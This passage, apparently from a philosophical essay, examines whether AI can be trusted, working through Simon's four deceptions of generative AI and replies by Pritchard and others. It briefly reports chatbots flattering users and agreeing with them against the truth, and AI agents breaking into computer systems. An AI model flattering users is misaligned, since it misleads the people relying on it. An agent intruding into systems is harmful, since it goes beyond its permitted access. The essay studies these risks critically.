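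Andrea Ferrario and colleagues have tried to defend a non-moral kind of trust by defining it as reliance without monitoring. A doctor trusts a diagnostic program in this sense if she has seen it do well many times and no longer checks it. Durán and Pozzi reply that ordinary reliance often goes unmonitored too. This seems right, since people who rely on an alarm clock rarely monitor it.

Ryan also fears that talk of trustworthy machines will let companies blame the machines when something goes wrong. Simon can accept nearly all of this, because she too denies that a machine alone can be an object of trust, and her account also considers the people who make it.

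Nickel's 2011 paper is a more direct challenge, because he defends trust in the artefact itself. He argues that when I turn the key of my Honda, I rely on the ignition to fire. Honda's employees do not make it fire, so I must be trusting the car to do so, rather than them. He thinks such trust combines a willingness to rely on the car with a sense of being entitled to its performance. This explains why people get angry at a car that won't start. It would make no sense to be angry at a coin for landing tails, though one might be annoyed if a vending machine failed to recognise the coin.

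Nickel identifies an attitude that is more than prediction. But he says that it need not involve anyone's duty and does not justify feeling betrayed, so it is not trust in Simon's strong sense. The Honda example is also compatible with trusting the company. Although I cannot trust its employees to fire the ignition, I can trust them to have tested it and to recall the car if they find a defect.

Nickel is more helpful on what designers owe users. Most people cannot assess a technology's risks, but they can understand that an authority will punish its maker for failures, or that an independent body has staked its reputation on the technology. Nickel argues that designers should supply such evidence, which would ease Simon's problem of competence. He also warns against inferring trust from use. One author writing about electronic voting in the United Arab Emirates concluded that voters trusted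 the system because nobody requested a recount, although people there had little choice but to accept it.

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, a definition that does not refer to motives or feelings. On their account, an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, and others come from what earlier systems of the same kind did that led people to keep making them. A cancer-detection program designed to crash whenever it sees a common tumour would work as designed, but it would be untrustworthy, because people keep making cancer-detection programs to find tumours.

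This account explains why different systems need different virtues. A program that scores loan applicants should be explainable because people need to know how to improve their score, while a patient may gain little from an explanation of a complicated diagnosis. But whether a system needs to be just then also depends on its function. If police forces keep buying a surveillance system because it is good at tracking dissidents, tracking dissidents is part of its function, and the system would seem more trustworthy the better it does this. Simon's separate moral requirement rules out this conclusion.

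Zanotti and colleagues propose separate notions of trust for people and for AI. Both require reliability and an ethical element, and both give some assurance to people who are vulnerable. The ethical element is good will or obligation for people, and fairness, transparency, respect for autonomy and human oversight for AI. They can therefore speak of trustworthy AI without attributing intentions to programs. The assurance is harder to explain for AI, because an algorithm that stops being fair can't be held to account like a friend who has wronged me by breaking a promise. If anyone is accountable for its fairness, it is the people who oversee it, so the assurance again depends on the system Simon describes.

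### Is trusting AI only trusting people?

Ryan's discussion of eBay raises probably the hardest objection to Simon. Ryan holds that buyers trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud, but rely on the website and its algorithms to work, however complicated the organisation becomes. If so, "trusting AI" only means trusting people while relying on a machine. According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop likewise holds that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

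Durán and Pozzi reply that developers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do. A patient may feel betrayed by a misdiagnosis that nobody behind the system could have expected. Ryan would answer that makers are still responsible for their products, but a company can owe compensation without having betrayed anyone. Durán and Pozzi's reply does not help Simon much, because on her account, too, the moral component comes from people. A failure for which no person is at fault is therefore not a breach of trust for either her or Ryan.

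Her better reply is that a system can be untrustworthy even when each of its parts is good. A hospital might have conscientious doctors and a skin-cancer program that did well in tests. But if the doctors have no time to question the program's results, or nobody has checked whether the test patients resembled the hospital's own, patients should not trust the diagnoses. Examining the doctors and the program separately might not reveal either problem.

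This is a good reason to assess whole systems when deciding whether to trust. It is a weaker reason to say that patients trust anything other than people, because the hospital is responsible for organising the work properly, and Ryan allows for trust in organisations. The objection therefore largely succeeds on whether people can trust AI. Simon and Ryan agree about the machine and now disagree mostly about whether to call the whole system "AI". Ryan's usage is less likely to mislead, since most people who hear that they can trust AI will think of the program.

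It would matter more if a group or institution could be trustworthy in a way that does not reduce to the trustworthiness of its members, and if the machines contributed to that. Durán and Pozzi limit their survey to individuals dealing with particular systems and leave trust at the level of groups and institutions to further research.

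## 2025 and 2026: generative AI, deception and misplaced trust

Most of the programs in the debate so far sort things, for example by finding tumours or scoring loan applicants. Generative AI produces text, images, sound and video, and people can talk with it. In a 2025 article in *Social Epistemology*, Simon argues that generative AI misleads people in four ways, which she calls quadruple deception. The University of Hamburg's *Newly published* (2025) summarises the article, and Simon wrote a shorter version, *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, for the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Deception matters to her because people who have a false picture of a source cannot judge well whether it deserves their trust.

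### The four deceptions

Some people mistake a chatbot for a human. Simon's examples are a customer who thinks he is writing to a service agent and, more worryingly, a client who thinks she is confiding in a psychotherapist. The worry dates back to the start of the field, when Alan Turing's test made this confusion the benchmark for artificial intelligence. People who make the mistake may credit the chatbot with understanding and believe what it tells them. When they find out the truth, they ideally come to expect only what the chatbot can deliver, but they may also stop trusting the institution that used it or begin to doubt that they can tell humans from machines at all.

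People also overrate AI's capabilities, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum was alarmed that users credited his simple chatbot ELIZA with empathy. Simon's 2024 slides refer to Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

Users can also misplace their trust by expecting a chatbot to care about them. A therapy client expects the therapist to say suitable things and to care about him, and Simon thinks a chatbot can do only the first. She grants that strict behaviourists may consider the relationship unnecessary and accept a chatbot as a full substitute. But she also writes that some users have killed themselves because they believed such systems were friends or therapists.

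False content made with generative AI deceives people too. Simon mentions scientific papers with invented references, and her slides show a fake picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket and a deepfake video of a German television presenter. Propaganda is old, but anyone can now produce convincing fakes quickly and spread them on social media. Some people will believe a politician's faked speech, while others will stop believing real speeches and may lose trust in politics, the media or science, whether or not these deserve it. This is Simon's clearest case of misplaced distrust, and the one in which somebody usually does intend to deceive, often a user rather than the developer.

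Finally, people mistake generation for retrieval. A search engine finds existing texts, whereas a language model writes new text from patterns in its training data. Simon therefore objects to presenting chatbots as the future of search and to building them into programs that people use to find things. In her slides she called this problem "context collapse" and illustrated it with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. She asks how someone who uses such a tool to look for an old email can be certain that the message existed before they searched for it. They might come to doubt their own memory as well as the program. Simon gives no instance of this happening.

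The article ends by assigning duties to those who design, develop and deploy generative AI, those who talk about it in public, and those who govern it. These duties would apply to the four deceptions in fairly obvious ways. Designers can make a chatbot identify itself and can mark generated text. Company heads and journalists can avoid exaggerating what generative AI does, much as Simon and Rieder had asked of people discussing the Corona-Warn-App. Governments have to deal with many of the deepfakes, because people who make them to deceive will not label them.

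### Deception without intent

Many philosophers hold that deception requires intent. Simon drops this requirement for three reasons. A false belief can do the same harm whether or not anyone meant to cause it. Outsiders often cannot find out what a company intended. And a definition that doesn't require intent makes it easier to hold developers responsible.

She compares this with discrimination law. The doctrine of disparate treatment requires intent, while under disparate impact it can be enough that a practice affects groups differently. A warehouse that hires only people over 1.80 metres tall will turn away most women, whether or not the manager means to. Intent is notoriously difficult to prove in court, and Simon thinks that people misled by AI face a similar difficulty. Her underlying premise is that those with more power bear more responsibility for what they do and fail to do.

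She anticipates the objection that this blurs the line between being deceived and making a mistake, but accepts the blurring on ethical grounds. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard does not accept it, and his *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026) cites her article as an example of a non-standard usage that confuses the question of whether AI deceives anyone.

Her analogy suggests a better reply. In American employment law, a practice with a disparate impact is not automatically illegal, because the employer can defend it as necessary for the job. One could similarly say that a company deceives its users if its product predictably gives them a false belief that the company could reasonably have prevented. By this standard, a company would deceive users with a chatbot that poses as a nurse, but not with a clearly labelled one, even if a few users overlooked the label.

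But this is close to the ordinary standard for negligence, for which courts can hold a company liable without calling it deception. Simon has good grounds for assigning responsibility without intent, but weaker grounds for redefining deception. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also redefines deception, but specifically for AI, which at least leaves the usual meaning intact for people. The redefinition is meant to support stricter standards for AI output than people ordinarily apply to one another.

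### Is a correct answer only luck?

Simon argues that generative AI calculates probable text with no grounding in truth, so a correct answer must be "epistemic luck". This inference is hasty, because a weather forecast is also a calculation of probabilities, and a forecaster who is right nine days out of ten is not merely lucky.

Pritchard has a stronger argument. He accepts that generative AI is reliable, in that most of its answers are true, but argues that a trustworthy source must also be safe, meaning that it could not easily have gone wrong. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but nobody should trust it if a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump.

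He thinks that knowledge requires safety too. If you conclude from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost, you are almost certainly right, but you do not know it. You would know it if you read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take care to print the correct numbers. Pritchard thinks that generative AI is like the parachute, since it usually gives accurate answers but can easily invent a fact or a source. People can therefore gain knowledge with its help if they check its answers, but not simply by trusting it.

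Pritchard also denies that anyone can properly trust a chatbot as they would a person, because a trustworthy informant has to believe what she says. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out that she didn't believe them. Ryan and Simon agree with Pritchard up to this point, but they allow that people can at least rely on a machine. Pritchard's "object trust" is little more than reliance, so he is claiming that people should not even rely on generative AI unless they check it.

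That seems too sweeping, because Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source. How easily an answer could have been false depends on the model and the question. A chatbot that names the capital of France correctly every time could not easily have been wrong about it, even if it sometimes invents court cases. Pritchard also infers that models are indifferent to truth from how readily they withdraw a false answer when a user objects. Training could also explain this behaviour, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, which tends to make them agree with users even when the users are wrong.

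Many chatbots now search the web and cite live pages. Users who find the claim on the cited page can rely on that page instead of on luck, but those who do not open it still depend on the chatbot's summary, and the link may make that feel safer than it is. Because these systems both retrieve and generate text, Simon's contrast between retrieval and generation no longer separates search engines from chatbots as neatly as it did.

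Mathematics gives a clearer test. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that OpenAI posted mathematics papers produced by an unreleased model in October 2026, and that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean, a proof-checking program, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it does not matter how the model found the proof. People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. After that, their belief in the theorem is as safe as a belief about a lottery result that they read in the newspaper.

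In both cases, checking entitles people to believe a particular answer. This supports Simon's advice to assess whole systems, because a model combined with a proof checker can be worth relying on when the model alone is not. But "luck" is the wrong word for the model's part, since nobody repeatedly proves hard theorems by luck, even if any single unchecked answer might be wrong. The proofs also count against Pritchard's description of generative AI as a successful mimic of human reasoning, since some of these problems had no human proof to imitate.

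### Whether AI is conscious

Simon considers it obvious that current AI systems have neither consciousness nor empathy and only simulate them. She cites the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The answers make sense even though the person doesn't understand them, so simulating understanding is not the same as understanding.

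At most, this shows that sensible answers do not prove understanding. A system that gives them may still have some understanding. Anthropic and Microsoft, which both build such systems, disagree about what they are, and neither company is neutral. Business Standard (2026), in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, was banning sustained and needless abuse of its models. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether they have moral status, that is, whether they matter morally for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, argues, like Simon, that AIs are not conscious, and adds that they do not suffer. Moral status is different from consciousness, though many philosophers think it depends on consciousness.

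"Obvious" is therefore too strong, but Simon's argument about trust does not depend on it. Users who take a chatbot's kind words as proof that it cares about them go beyond their evidence, whatever its inner life is like. Simon overlooks the opposite error. People can underrate AI, for example by assuming that it cannot do mathematics, and then distrust answers they could have checked and used.

### Vigilance towards chatbots

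Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests that the vigilance Simon recommended in 2010 may fail with chatbots even without deception. People who speak fluently about a difficult subject usually know something about it, and people who put effort into someone else's problem usually care. A chatbot produces fluent and friendly text with almost no effort. Maynard calls its fluency and friendliness "honest non-signals" because the chatbot really has these features, but they do not indicate knowledge or care as they would in a person.

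The company behind a chatbot may well have interests of its own, even though the chatbot, like Shapin's gentlemen, seems to have no motive to lie because it earns no commission. A chatbot may also sound just as confident where its training data are thin, which is the failure Hardwig had in mind when he asked that colleagues know the limits of their own knowledge. Users who ask it whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy are also handing over their vigilance.

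Maynard presents all this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly. One study he cites, with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, found that AI-written messages changed people's attitudes more than human-written ones did, but it measured only short-term changes on particular topics. In another, with 666 participants, those who used AI more often scored lower on critical thinking, but this may just be because less critical people use AI more. People learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount a chatbot's fluency too.

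Maynard denies that honest non-signals are deceptions. Under Simon's wider definition, they would count as deceptions whenever they give users false beliefs. The choice of remedy matters more than whether the term applies. Labelling a chatbot as a machine helps people who would have taken it for a human, but it would not have helped ELIZA's users, who already knew they were talking to a machine. Maynard therefore suggests that chatbots should signal their uncertainty and limitations. He also wants researchers to test whether users stay more alert if they have to think about a question before they see the answer.

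### Simon's public statements in 2026

In 2026 Simon continued to lecture on the four deceptions, but in interviews she spoke more about what AI companies owe the public. On 14 September, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues discussed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed by other AI chiefs, for better control and slower development of powerful models (*Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, "Is slower AI research needed?", 2026). Two days later Simon replied on German public radio that slowing down is not enough and that developers must first make AI safer (Deutschlandfunk, *KI-Entwicklung verlangsamen reicht nicht, man muss sie zuerst sicherer machen*, 2026).

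She accused the developers of negligence for connecting such powerful systems to the internet. The charge follows from her premise that power brings responsibility for omissions, and it does not require intent to harm. In *KI ist ein sehr konservatives Instrument* ("AI is a very conservative instrument"), published in IP in 2023, she had already criticised companies for releasing immature technology while ignoring the problems it creates.

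Simon also told Deutschlandfunk that rules cannot control these systems, which is surprising from someone who advises the European Commission on the AI Act. A week later, according to the University of Hamburg, she told the newspaper FAZ that firms must be liable for what they delegate to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Liability is also a rule, but the two statements are compatible if she thinks the threat of paying damages can influence companies even though no rule reliably controls the systems.

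The demand for liability comes from her view that a machine cannot bear responsibility. In an interview with Müller-Waldeck (2020), she said that responsibility may fall on the maker or the user, depending on the context. By 2026 she was more definite, saying that a firm that hands a task to an agent has to answer for the result. This partly settles how to divide blame within a socio-technical system, a question she had left open in 2015.

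Since November 2026, xAI's Grok Bot has been able to make phone calls for users in the United States. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung* ("AI agents and the AI Act") explains that the bot must identify itself as a virtual assistant, which addresses Simon's worry about mistaking machines for people. But xAI's terms make the user solely responsible for the calls. Under Simon's principle, a business that used the bot would have to answer for what the bot said. xAI could still be responsible for a defect in the bot, because in 2020 Simon held makers responsible for harm that falls within their own remit.

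In October, Bergt (2026) asked Simon in *Wie gefährlich ist KI wirklich?* ("How dangerous is AI really?") whether AI is as great a danger as the climate crisis or war. Simon found this hard to quantify but said AI is a danger, though in a different way than people usually present it. She also said that what people want is not what is good for them. Chatbots that flatter users are an example, since people sometimes rate a flattering answer above a correct one.

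Later that month she discussed the humanising of AI on Deutschlandfunk, in a programme about whether we should be nice to chatbots. If chatbots have no experiences, as Simon holds, nobody owes them kindness for their own sake. Whether to be polite would then depend on the effects on people, who might pick up bad habits from being rude or come to treat a chatbot as a friend.

In November, according to *Schäden durch KI-Agenten* (2026) ("Damage caused by AI agents"), Simon made her most radical proposal. She suggested prison sentences for chief executives, because hackers who break into computer systems face years in prison while people merely shrug when AI agents do the same. This goes well beyond her 2025 argument. A firm can owe damages for harm it never intended, but a prison sentence usually requires intent, or at least serious negligence. A hacker means to break in, whereas a chief executive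 may not have known what the company's agents were doing. Prosecutors would have to prove what a particular executive knew or recklessly ignored, and Simon left intent out of her definition of deception partly because such things are hard to prove.
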